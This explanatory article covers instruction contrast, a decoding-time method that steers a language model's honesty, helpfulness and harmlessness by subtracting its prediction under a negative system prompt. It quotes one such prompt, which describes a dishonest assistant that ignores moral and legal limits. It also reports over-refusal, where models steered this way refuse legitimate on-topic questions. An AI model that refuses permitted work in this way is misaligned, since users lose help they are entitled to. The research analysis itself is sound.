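# Steering a language model's honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness at decoding time with paired positive and negative instructions

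## What are paired positive and negative instructions?

Paired positive and negative instructions are two prompts for the same language model. The positive instruction asks for a trait, such as honesty, and the negative one asks for its opposite or for a behaviour that competes with it. At every step of a reply, a program runs the model under both instructions, subtracts part of the negative prediction from the positive one, and uses the result to choose the next piece of text. This doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Researchers have tried this procedure, called instruction contrast, mostly on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

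### From scores to text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.72 times as likely, and one whose logit is 7 higher is about 1,100 times as likely.

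Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after removing unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 95%. The new token is added to the text, and the model predicts the next one. The choice of procedure matters for steering because the second most likely token can appear under sampling but never under greedy decoding.

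Most chat models also receive a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the user's message to set the model's role and rules. Positive and negative instructions usually go there. The model computes its predictions from the whole text, so changing the system prompt changes the probabilities for every token of the reply. P+ stands for the next-token probabilities under the positive instruction, and P- for those under the negative one.

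### The three aims

The three traits come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that defined an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not misstate its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues called these criteria "subtle and ambiguous" and expected them to conflict. For example, an assistant can't help a user build a bomb without risking harm to others.

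Experiments measure something much narrower. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, tested all three traits and used a stand-in for each:

- For helpfulness they measured context-faithfulness: answering from the text supplied in the prompt when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. If the prompt states that Paris is the capital of the United States, the faithful answer to a question about Paris's country is "United States".
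- For honesty they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common human falsehoods, and FActScore, which checks the individual facts in a longer text.
- For harmlessness they counted safe replies to the adversarial prompts of a benchmark called SafeEdit.

None of these stand-ins tests calibration, follow-up questions or honesty about the model's own abilities. They can also conflict, since the answer about Paris that earns credit for helpfulness is false. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) did not test honesty, and scored helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with reward models, which are trained on human preferences to give a response a numerical score for one trait. "More helpful" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers on the same method.

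### A real pair

In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) wanted safer replies. Their positive instruction was the system prompt of Llama 2, a family of openly downloadable models from Meta. It begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant", rules out harmful, biased or illegal content, and tells the model to explain what is wrong with a senseless question and not to make things up. Their default negative instruction begins "You are a flattering, unhelpful, disrespectful, and dishonest AI Assistant", then forbids disobedience, sets aside moral and legal limits, and permits false information.

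The two instructions are not exact opposites. The pair was meant to improve safety, but the Llama 2 prompt combines honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the negative instruction reverses all three. The negative instruction also adds flattery and total obedience, which the Llama 2 prompt never mentions. Subtracting its prediction may therefore push a reply away from harm, falsehood, flattery and compliance. The push away from compliance could also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

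Bi and colleagues' pair for context-faithfulness is far narrower. The positive instruction reads "Please answer the question faithfully based on the provided context." The negative instruction is to answer from the model's "own parametric knowledge", meaning what it learned in training. This is a habit that competes with the wanted behaviour, not a malicious one.

### Why subtract?

An instruction shifts the probabilities of tokens, but often not enough to change which token is most likely. Bi and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In one example, they asked for the official language of the country of Marcellin Champagnat, a Frenchman, and the model strongly favored "French" over "English". They then added a positive instruction and a false statement that the official language of France is English. The logit of "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1 and that of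 "French" fell from 19.3 to 17.6. "French" went from more than 1,000 times as likely as "English" to about 1.7 times as likely, so greedy decoding still chose "French".

Bi and colleagues call such cases "stubborn knowledge". Their before-and-after figures combine the effects of the false statement and the instruction, so they don't isolate the instruction's contribution. The figures do show that a very large shift can leave the output unchanged.

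A negative instruction helps if it moves the logits of the same tokens in the opposite direction. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that under the negative instruction "French" has a logit of 19 and "English" has a logit of 13. Subtracting half of each from the logits under the positive instruction gives 17.6 − 9.5 = 8.1 for "French" and 17.1 − 6.5 = 10.6 for "English", so "English" now has the higher score. The subtraction gives less weight to what the two predictions share and more to how they differ. The fraction subtracted, here one half, is the contrast strength, gamma.

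The method assumes that the negative prediction resembles the mistakes the model still makes under the positive instruction. If an instruction to be dishonest produces only exaggerated lies, subtracting the negative prediction steers the model away from text it wouldn't have written anyway, and its plausible errors remain.

### The usual route: fine-tuning

The standard way to give a model a trait is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. Three forms of fine-tuning appear often in this literature.

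Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies. Each step of training makes the tokens of the example a little more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chose between two responses at each turn of a conversation. A preference model, a kind of reward model, learned from those choices, and its scores served as the reward for training the assistant. Many groups use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this last step, which limits how much each update can change the model.

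Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model's weights to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

Fine-tuning needs data and computing power, and the trait it instils is hard to switch off, whereas anyone can change an instruction between requests. The two methods can also be combined. Askell and colleagues steered a model with a long prompt of 14 invented conversations, then trained the prompt's effect into the weights, which they called context distillation. They found that prompting can beat fine-tuning when training data is very scarce. But they worried that a prompt may get the model to imitate honest-sounding people in its training data without making it honest about what it can do. Their example was a model that implies it can book a flight.

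### Where the method came from

Subtracting an unwanted prediction is a technique older than chat models. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) ran one model twice, once on a plain text and once with an added line describing the text as containing, say, threats or hateful language. The procedure then lowered the probability of words that the added line had made more likely. It required only a written description of the unwanted behaviour. There was no positive instruction, so the comparison was with the model's ordinary prediction.

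Two months later Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, created the contrast by training. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, on about 160,000 toxic online comments and another on some 1.4 million non-toxic ones. At each token they added the difference between the two copies' predictions to the prediction of an unmodified GPT-2. They also tested the non-toxic copy alone, which gives the comparison that matters most for instruction contrast. With 25 attempts per prompt, plain GPT-2 wrote something toxic at least once for 52% of prompts. The non-toxic copy alone reduced this only to 46%, while the full contrast reduced it to 13%. The experiment doesn't show whether a positive written instruction would gain as much from being paired with a negative one.

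*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its common name. It subtracts the prediction of a small model from that of a large one, for instance OPT-125M from OPT-13B, which is about a hundred times larger. The aim was to reduce repetition and topic drift rather than to steer a moral trait. Small models have these faults more than large ones do, so the subtraction suppresses them. A very crude model that only counts short word sequences worked poorly as the small model, because its errors no longer resembled those of the large model. Using a negative instruction likewise assumes that the errors it produces resemble the model's ordinary ones. To keep the subtraction from promoting nonsense, the method admits only tokens to which the large model gives a reasonably high probability, and most later versions kept this plausibility filter.

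Running two models is cumbersome, and much of the later work surveyed in Zheng and Li's *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) gets the weaker prediction from inside a single model. DoLa, a frequent point of comparison, takes it from the model's early layers. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, used a technique from image generation to strengthen a prompt's effect. They contrasted the model's prediction given the prompt with its prediction given no prompt or a "negative prompt". *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) later combined this guidance with a plausibility filter to keep models following their system prompts.

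*Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) came closest to the present method. They used one model and corrupted its instruction by shuffling the words, replacing them with random ones, deleting the instruction, or telling the model to "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked." Subtracting the prediction under the opposite instruction helped most. They wanted to improve performance on tasks such as writing titles or correcting grammar, so this instruction reversed the task rather than a trait.

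Zhong and colleagues applied the idea to safety in February 2024, using the pair of system prompts described above. In August 2024, Fu and colleagues gave each trait its own pair and let users set the relative weight of each pair. To produce the prompts, they collected high-scoring and low-scoring responses and asked a stronger model to write instructions that would encourage each kind. In February 2026, Bi and colleagues used the same method for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, changing only the pair of instructions for each trait.

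### What a fair test has to separate

Instruction contrast always includes the positive instruction, so a gain over a model with no instruction combines the effect of that instruction with the effect of the contrast. Zhong and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, on 200 dangerous questions. The positive instruction alone, the Llama 2 prompt, raised its safety score from 25% to 69%, and the contrast raised it further to 76.5%, so most of the improvement came from the prompt. For each trait, the right baseline for testing whether the contrast adds anything is therefore the same model with the same positive instruction and ordinary decoding.

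Testing whether the contrast matches training requires a separate comparison, in which one copy of a model is fine-tuned for the trait, another copy of the same model is steered towards it, and both take the same test. The method works only if the model follows instructions well enough for the two prompts to produce different predictions, and much of that ability usually comes from fine-tuning. Many of the models in these experiments had already gone through SFT, and some through RLHF as well. The contrast may therefore be replacing training in some experiments and adding to earlier training in others.

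## How are the two predictions combined into one next token?

Zhong and colleagues published the procedure as a short program, a loop that runs once for every token of the reply. Later papers changed the formula in the middle of the loop and kept the rest:

1. The program holds two copies of the context. One contains the positive instruction and the user's request, and the other contains the negative instruction and the same request. Both also contain the reply so far, which is empty at the start.
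2. The model reads each copy and produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It uses the same weights both times.
3. The program combines the two sets of logits into one score per token. Most versions first rule out tokens that are very unlikely under the positive instruction.
4. The program picks one token, either the one with the highest score or a random draw.
5. It appends that token to both copies and returns to step 2.

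The negative copy supplies only a prediction to subtract, not a separate reply, and this requires a second pass through the model for each token.

### Why both copies share one reply

Bi and colleagues synchronise the copies because, if each wrote its own reply, the two texts would soon diverge and the subtraction would lose its meaning. Given a dangerous request, for example, the positive copy might begin "Sorry, I can't" and the negative copy "Sure, here is". The model would then predict "help" for one and "how" for the other. Subtracting would penalise words that fit after "here is", which has nothing to do with safety. When both copies contain the same reply, only the instruction differs, so it must account for any difference between the predictions.

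Because both copies share the chosen tokens, once the program has chosen "Sorry", P- describes how a dishonest, rude assistant would continue a reply that opens with "Sorry". The model may continue the refusal under both instructions, in which case the contrast has little effect after that and most of the steering happens in the opening tokens. Or it may turn back towards compliance under the negative instruction, and then the contrast keeps steering the reply away from compliance.

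### The score

Bi and colleagues give each permitted token the score

score = log P+ − gamma × log P-

where log is the natural logarithm. A softmax over the scores then yields the final probabilities. At gamma 0 the formula reduces to ordinary decoding under the positive instruction.

Zhong and colleagues subtract logits rather than log-probabilities. The result is the same because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by every token at a given step. The constants shift all the scores equally, which leaves the final probabilities unchanged.

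The formula is easier to interpret after a small rearrangement:

score = (1 − gamma) × log P+ + gamma × log(P+/P-)

The log P+ term gives higher scores to tokens that are more likely under the positive instruction, and it doesn't use the negative instruction. The contrast term, which contains the ratio P+/P-, raises the scores of tokens that are more likely under the positive instruction than under the negative one, even if they are rare under both.

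In an invented example of the two parts at work, a user has asked for something dangerous, and the model is about to write the first token of its reply. The remaining probability lies on other tokens.

| Token | P+ | P- | P+/P- | Score, gamma 0 | Score, gamma 0.5 | Score, gamma 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.625 | −0.69 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| "Sorry" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | −0.92 | 0.58 | 1.48 |
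| a nonsense token | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | −6.91 | −1.15 | 2.30 |

With the positive instruction alone, greedy decoding picks "Sure". At gamma 0.5 it picks "Sorry", and at gamma 0.8 it picks nonsense.

The gaps in log probability determine the gamma at which one token overtakes another. "Sure" leads "Sorry" by log(0.50/0.40) = 0.22 under the positive instruction and by log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 under the negative one. "Sorry" therefore overtakes "Sure" when gamma times 2.77 exceeds 0.22, at a gamma of about 0.08. The nonsense token trails "Sorry" by 5.99 under the positive instruction and by 8.52 under the negative one, so it overtakes "Sorry" at a gamma of 5.99/8.52, or about 0.70.

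The same rule holds for any two tokens. At gamma 0.5, the token ranked lower under the positive instruction moves ahead only if the other token's lead in log-probability is more than twice as large under the negative instruction. If the lead is the same under both instructions, no gamma below 1 can change which token ranks higher.

### What the ratio measures

Imagine that someone tosses a fair coin, gives the model the positive or the negative instruction accordingly, and shows a reader only the reply. The reader has to guess the instruction. Before the first token the odds are even. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds after it:

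new odds = old odds × P+/P-

If the reply opens with "Sorry", the odds are 8 to 1 (89%) that the positive instruction produced it, but if it opens with "Sure", the probability is only 38%. Each further token multiplies the odds by its own ratio, as long as both probabilities are based on the same preceding text, which is another reason to have both predictions continue the same reply. The ratio can therefore be used to classify which instruction produced the text, without training a classifier.

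The ratio of a token's probability under the positive instruction to its probability under the negative one reflects any difference between text written under the two instructions, including tone, length and common opening words. It measures honesty or harmlessness only as far as that trait is part of the difference. The ratio is highest for the nonsense token, at 100 to 1, because a token can be very rare under the positive instruction and still far rarer under the negative one.

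Fu and colleagues use the ratio alone, which corresponds to gamma 1. To steer several traits together, they compute a ratio for each trait's pair of instructions, multiply each ratio by a weight that the user sets, add the results and take the logarithm of the sum. Because they add before taking the logarithm, strong evidence for one trait can outweigh strong evidence against another. For example, if two traits each have a weight of 0.5, a token with a ratio of 8 for one and 0.1 for the other gets a weighted sum of 4.05. A neutral token would get 1, so this token scores well even though it is ten times as likely under the second trait's negative instruction as under its positive one. Averaging the logarithms instead would give the equivalent of 0.89, slightly worse than neutral.

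### Does the score maximise mutual information?

Bi and colleagues describe their subtraction as "mathematically equivalent to maximizing the mutual information" between the token and the positive instruction while reducing the influence of the negative one, but this is true only in a special case.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, averaged over all their possible values. It belongs to the whole pair of distributions, so the choice of a single token can't maximise it. The quantity that applies to one token is pointwise mutual information: the logarithm of the token's probability given the instruction, divided by its probability overall. In the coin-toss setting the overall probability is the average of P+ and P-. This gives

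log(P+ / (½P+ + ½P-))

which rises whenever P+/P- rises. Ranking tokens by pointwise mutual information is thus the same as ranking them by the ratio, and the score does that only at gamma 1. Li and colleagues, whose original formula has no weight on the subtraction, make a narrower claim that does hold. If one model supplies both predictions and one of them lacks the prompt, their method matches an older objective from dialogue systems that maximises the pointwise mutual information between prompt and continuation.

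Bi and colleagues set gamma to 0.5 in all their reported text experiments, and at that value maximising the score is not equivalent to maximising mutual information. In the example above, the nonsense token has the highest mutual information with the positive instruction, but "Sorry" has the highest score. This difference is useful because a method that maximised mutual information would choose the nonsense token, whereas the remaining weight on log P+ keeps that token's score low.

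### Where the two instructions agree

At many points in a reply the instruction hardly matters. After "United", in a sentence about the country, "States" is likely under any system prompt. If P+ and P- are both equal to P, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score becomes

score = (1 − gamma) × log P

This has the same effect as changing the sampling temperature, the number that all the logits are divided by before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Multiplying by (1 − gamma) is the same as dividing by 1/(1 − gamma), so a gamma of 0.5 is equivalent to sampling at temperature 2. At that setting, two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% end up at 75% and 25%.

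When gamma is below 1, the order of the tokens stays the same, so greedy decoding is unaffected. At 1, every score is 0 and all permitted tokens tie. Above 1, the order reverses and the least likely permitted token ranks first. Zhong and colleagues saw results worsen at 1.1 in a 7-billion-parameter model and attributed this to disturbed logits on normal tokens, which the reversal would produce.

When a generic token is equally likely under both instructions, the subtraction halves its log-probability. This narrows the gaps between such tokens but raises their scores, because log-probabilities are negative. Bi and colleagues instead say that the subtraction dampens these scores.

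### The guidance form

The temperature effect is easy to remove. For any gamma below 1, dividing every score by (1 − gamma) leaves the order unchanged and gives

(1 + w) × log P+ − w × log P-, where w = gamma / (1 − gamma)

If the two predictions agree, this is simply log P, the model's ordinary prediction. The contrast now acts only where the instructions differ.

Sanchez and colleagues use this same form for classifier-free guidance and derive it through the same use of Bayes' rule. They start from the model's prediction without the prompt and multiply it by the probability that the prompt belongs with the token, raised to a power. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the token's probability with the prompt divided by its probability without it. The model computes both probabilities, so guidance needs no separate classifier. Replacing the missing prompt with a negative one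 gives instruction contrast. They also call the power gamma, but their gamma equals 1 + w, so their value of 1 is ordinary prompting and their value of 2 matches a gamma of 0.5 here.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same form to contrast a large model with a small one. They said they chose it to keep the strength of the contrast separate from the sampling temperature. They also rewrote it as P+ × (P+/P-)^w, before normalisation, where P+ is the large model's prediction and P- is the small one's. As w grows without limit, all the probability goes to the token with the highest ratio, which is Li and colleagues' original method. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, apply the form to one model under two system prompts. They take the logits under the wanted prompt and add a multiple of the difference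 between those and the logits under a default or negative prompt.

The papers' settings look quite different until they are on one scale:

| Paper | Setting in its own notation | gamma | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and Lewis | beta 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Bi and colleagues | gamma 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Zhong and colleagues, written replies | alpha 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Zhong and colleagues, multiple choice | alpha 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
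| Dong and colleagues | alpha 1 to 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 3 |
| Fu and colleagues | ratio alone | 1 | infinite |

Dong and colleagues ran their experiments at temperature 0, which means greedy decoding, so with the same prompts the plain subtraction would have given them the same replies. Under sampling the two forms can behave very differently. To see how far apart they are, take the example again and spread the remaining probability evenly over 1,000 other tokens. These are the chances of drawing each token:

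| Token | Positive instruction alone | Plain score, gamma 0.5 | Guidance form, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 50% | 5% | 8% |
| "Sorry" | 40% | 17% | 87% |
| the nonsense token | 0.1% | 3% | 3% |
| the 1,000 others together | 10% | 75% | 2% |

Both forms rank "Sorry" first. But three in four tokens drawn from the plain score are ones that hardly ever appeared before, because flattening the distribution raises a thousand tiny probabilities and lowers two large ones. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance instead makes the model's predictions less spread out. Sampling from the plain score at temperature (1 − gamma), here 0.5, gives the guidance form.

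This affects whether a comparison can separate the effect of the contrast from that of the positive instruction. Under greedy decoding, any change in the output comes from the contrast, or from a filter if the baseline samples without one. Under sampling at a fixed temperature, switching on the plain score also changes how random the text is, so a difference in quality could come from the contrast or from the change in randomness.

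### The plausibility filter

Neither form gets rid of the nonsense token, and a 3% chance of nonsense at each step would soon ruin a paragraph. Li and colleagues found a real example in a passage where "1961" was a correct continuation. Their large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and their small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. The ratio was so large that "NetMessage" had the highest contrast of any token.

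They also describe the opposite error. The tokeniser splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The contrast is then almost zero, lower than for many bad continuations, so the subtraction ranks those continuations above a token that both models predict correctly.

One rule deals with both errors. The program permits a token only if

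P+ ≥ λ × (the highest P+ of any token)

and gives every other token a score of minus infinity. Li and colleagues set the threshold λ to 0.1 (they call it alpha), so a permitted token is at least a tenth as likely as the favourite. "NetMessage" fails. After "unic", "orn" is the only token that passes, and it wins whatever its contrast. In the invented example the cut-off is 0.05, which leaves "Sure" and "Sorry". Sampling from the plain score now yields "Sorry" 76% of the time instead of 17%, and the guidance form yields it 91% of the time.

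The filter matters even more in Fu and colleagues' method. At gamma 1, all tokens that pass the filter get the same score when the two instructions produce the same predictions. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.095 under both instructions, and the threshold is 0.1 times the top token's probability, both pass and sampling picks each of them half the time.

The rule does not follow from the Bayesian derivation. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, which adds the rule to classifier-free guidance, acknowledges that it departs from the probabilistic interpretation and justifies it by results. The paper's intuition is that a token with a very low probability under the ordinary prompt is a bad choice even if the implicit classifier gives it a high score.

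Bi and colleagues tested what happens without the filter. They used questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, and counted the share of outputs that contained either the passage's answer or the model's original one. They call this the hit rate:

| Model | Contrast without filter | Contrast with filter | Ordinary decoding |
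|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.7% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.8% | 85.5% | 83.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.9% | 91.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.4% | 89.8% | 88.8% |

The hit rate stays within 2 points of ordinary decoding with the filter, but falls by 26 to 48 points without it. Because the measure gives equal credit for the faithful answer and the unfaithful one, it shows only whether the model still produces a relevant answer, which it often doesn't without the filter. It isn't evidence that the contrast makes a model more helpful.

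The cause of the collapse is less clear. Bi and colleagues blame tokens like "NetMessage", whose tiny P- inflates their score. But at gamma 0.5 such tokens are unlikely to be chosen. To beat a token that is almost certain under both instructions, they need a P- smaller than the square of their P+. "NetMessage" would score −4.5, about the same as a token with a probability of 1 in 9,000 under both instructions.

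Flattening is another possible cause of the collapse. Bi and colleagues describe the next token as "sampled" from the adjusted distribution, and they specify greedy decoding only for their experiments with images. If they sampled the text too, an effective temperature of 2 over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens could cause much of the collapse by itself. The loop published by Zhong and colleagues has no filter and uses the same gamma for written replies, but it always takes the top token, and they report no such collapse. This fits the explanation but is only suggestive, because they used other instructions and other tests.

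A filter can also improve sampled text by itself, since it removes unlikely tokens much as nucleus sampling does. O'Brien and Lewis tested this with their pair of models by keeping the filter and setting the contrast to zero. On school mathematics problems, the filter alone helped when the model sampled a single solution. When they sampled many solutions and took the majority answer, the full contrast helped but the filter alone did not. Bi and colleagues' ablation does not test the positive instruction with the filter and no contrast. Greedy decoding does not need this test, because the most likely token always passes the filter.

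### What the filter rules out

The filter uses only P+, which limits what the contrast can change. With a threshold of 0.1, the contrast can never select a token that is less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token under the positive instruction, no matter how large gamma is or how well the negative instruction works. It can therefore promote a close runner-up, but it can't produce a refusal from a model that is almost certain to comply even with the positive instruction.

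Bi and colleagues list three cases in which positive prompting failed to make Llama 2 follow a false statement in the prompt. In one, about Marcellin Champagnat, "French" was still 1.7 times as likely as the faithful answer, "English". In another, about the official language of the racing driver Roberto Merhi's country, "Spanish" was 3.6 times as likely as the faithful "Arabic". Both faithful answers would pass a threshold of 0.1, and a good negative instruction could then make them the highest-scoring tokens.

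The remaining question asked which continent the band Blur comes from, after a statement that London is in Australia. "Europe" had a logit of 22.7 and "Australia" 18.1, which makes "Europe" about 100 times as likely. Before the positive prompt was added, the gap between the two logits was 13.7. If the negative instruction restored that gap, the score alone would favour "Australia" at any gamma above 0.34, but a threshold of 0.1 would still block it. Bi and colleagues don't give the threshold they used. A threshold below 0.01 would let "Australia" through, along with every other token that is equally unlikely.

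## Which pairs of instructions work, and how strong should the contrast be?

The contrast amplifies whatever differs between the two predictions, so the negative instruction determines what the method strengthens. To test how much the content of the negative instruction matters, Zhong and colleagues kept the Llama 2 system prompt as the positive instruction for Alpaca-7B, changed only the negative one, and measured accuracy on two multiple-choice tests. CValues has 1,712 questions about responsible behaviour, and SafetyBench has 11,435 on topics such as ethics, illegal acts and mental health.

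| Negative instruction | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast (ordinary decoding) | 68.80% | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| No system prompt | 71.42% | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| Random words | 71.72% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| Opposite words | 72.14% | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Rewritten opposite | 72.49% | 57.6% | 60.7% |

Every row includes the positive instruction, so the differences come from the contrast. ChatGPT wrote the random-words instruction by replacing the content of the Llama 2 prompt with nonsense about a "polka-dotted, acrobatic, and pineapple-scented juggler". Although this negative instruction has nothing to do with harm or dishonesty, it raises the CValues score by 2.9 points, compared with 3.7 for the best negative instruction.

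A contrast with a juggler prompt mostly isolates the effect of the Llama 2 prompt itself, so it can't isolate harmlessness. Alpaca-7B scores 65.77% on CValues with no system prompt and 68.80% with the positive instruction. Subtracting the prediction made without a prompt raises the score further, to 71.42%. This is the same operation as classifier-free guidance, and it strengthens everything the positive instruction changes, including tone and general caution. Asking for the opposite of the trait in the negative instruction adds only about another point on CValues.

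The results differ on SafetyBench. In English, the positive instruction raises the score only from 59.9% to 60.2%, so the contrast has almost no benefit to amplify, and contrasting it with no prompt lowers the score by five points. Contrasting it with random words doesn't help either. Only the rewritten opposite beats ordinary decoding in both languages, by 1.2 points in Chinese and 0.5 in English. The meaning of the negative instruction therefore matters here, but the gain is small.

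The difference between the two opposites could also matter for safety. The version with opposite words describes an assistant that is both unhelpful and unsafe. An unhelpful assistant might well refuse a dangerous request, so subtracting its prediction could make refusals less likely. The rewritten version, which adds that the assistant must obey every command, did better on all three measures, though the difference on CValues was about six questions.

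### How much damage should the negative instruction do?

Zhong and colleagues also ran negative instructions on their own, with ordinary decoding. On CValues, they found a strong correlation between how much a negative instruction lowered the score by itself and how much it raised the score in the contrast. With Alpaca-7B, the rewritten opposite lowered the score by 4.7 points on its own and raised it by 3.7 in the contrast. Removing the system prompt fits the pattern, with a loss of 3.0 points and a gain of 2.6. A negative instruction doesn't have to be malicious to work, as long as the model does worse under it than under the positive one.

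This suggests running the negative instruction alone before using a pair, to see whether it lowers the score. If it has little effect on the model, there is little to subtract. But the size of the drop doesn't reliably predict the gain from subtraction from one test to another. On 200 dangerous questions, the rewritten opposite lowered Alpaca-7B's score by 45 points when used alone and raised it by 7.5 when subtracted. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, the drop was 13.5 points and the gain was 11.5. Part of the drop may come from crudely harmful answers that the model wouldn't have given otherwise, so subtracting them would help little.

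The exact wording seems to matter less. ChatGPT rewrote the opposite instruction in eight ways, and Vicuna-7B, another instruction-following model, scored higher on CValues with every version than with ordinary decoding. The scores were similar across versions. But even random words help on CValues, at least with Alpaca-7B, so this was an easy test.

### The default system prompt as the negative

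In their main experiments, Dong and colleagues use the default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", as the negative instruction instead of writing an opposite. The positive instruction is whatever system prompt the operator wants the model to follow. They call the weight on the difference "system prompt strength". It is the w in the guidance form, where w = 1 corresponds to a gamma of 0.5.

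They wanted models to behave in ways that conflict with the usual assistant manner, and tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Because w = 0 is greedy decoding under the same system prompt, these changes come from the contrast alone:

- **Playing a weak student.** Under the prompt alone, Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of school mathematics problems. This fell to 31.5% at w = 1 and 11% at w = 2, which was the aim.
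- **Following format rules.** On IFEval, which checks constraints such as length limits, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 71.8% to 80.3% at w = 1. The average gain across the five models was 3.1 points.
- **Adopting a persona's views.** Qwen-2.5-7B went from 0.60 to 0.71 at w = 1 on a steerability scale that runs from 0 to 1.
- **Writing for a given age.** Qwen-2.5-14B missed the target reading level by 3.4 school grades under the prompt alone and by 2.1 at w = 1.

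The fifth task shows what the default prompt fails to separate. OffTopicEval gives the model a narrow role, such as medical assistant, and checks whether it answers questions within the role and refuses others. Some of the off-topic questions are adversarial, written to trick the model into answering. Dong and colleagues also tried an explicit negative instruction here, which describes an overly helpful assistant that answers every question whatever its role. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

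| Negative instruction | w | Answers on-topic questions | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses adversarial ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default prompt | 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Default prompt | 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Explicit | 1 | 98.2% | 44.1% | 3.1% |
| Explicit | 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

With the default prompt as the negative, the model became more likely to refuse every kind of question. On-topic acceptance fell in all five models, although Dong and colleagues describe it as stable. With the explicit negative instruction, the model refused ordinary off-topic questions at a similar rate and still answered 96% of the legitimate ones. This instruction was much less effective against adversarial questions, and the other four models refused those less often than under the prompt alone. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it also lowered the refusal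 rate for ordinary off-topic questions from 65.5% to about 54%, when it should have raised it. Subtracting a negative instruction can therefore have the opposite effect to the one its wording suggests.

None of the five tasks measures honesty or harmlessness. The default prompt would be an awkward negative instruction for helpfulness, since it already asks for a helpful assistant.

Dong and colleagues also tested five wordings of the same positive instruction. With these, Qwen-2.5-7B scored between 56.8% and 63.8% on IFEval without contrast, and between 65.0% and 68.6% with contrast at w = 1. The wording that scored lowest without contrast scored highest with it, a gain of 11.8 points. But the best score with contrast was only 4.8 points above the best without it, so a poorly worded positive instruction can make the contrast look more valuable than it is.

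### Writing the pair from scored replies

Fu and colleagues have models write the instructions. For each trait, the procedure starts with a few user questions and a pool of four replies to each:

1. A reward model scores the replies for the trait.
2. A language model sees the two best replies as examples and writes another. It does the same with the two worst.
3. The reward model scores the new replies, and the pool keeps the two best and the two worst.
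4. After three rounds, the procedure selects the two questions with the widest gap between best and worst reply. A stronger model compares those replies and writes an instruction that would encourage the good ones, and another that would encourage the bad ones.

One question in the pool was how to invest in a 401(k), an American retirement account. Over the rounds, the best helpfulness score rose from 3.44 to 6.54, and the best reply grew from a short paragraph into a long list of steps and tips. The worst score fell from 0.93 to −0.51. Across questions, the correlation between helpfulness score and length rose sharply. Fu and colleagues stopped at three rounds partly because they feared the procedure was exploiting the reward model's bias toward long replies.

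The finished instructions still reflect that preference. The positive helpfulness instruction asks for detailed explanations, extra resources, examples and answers to likely follow-up questions, while the negative one asks for the bare minimum of information. The pair therefore contrasts replies by length as well as helpfulness. Reward models also score the final results.

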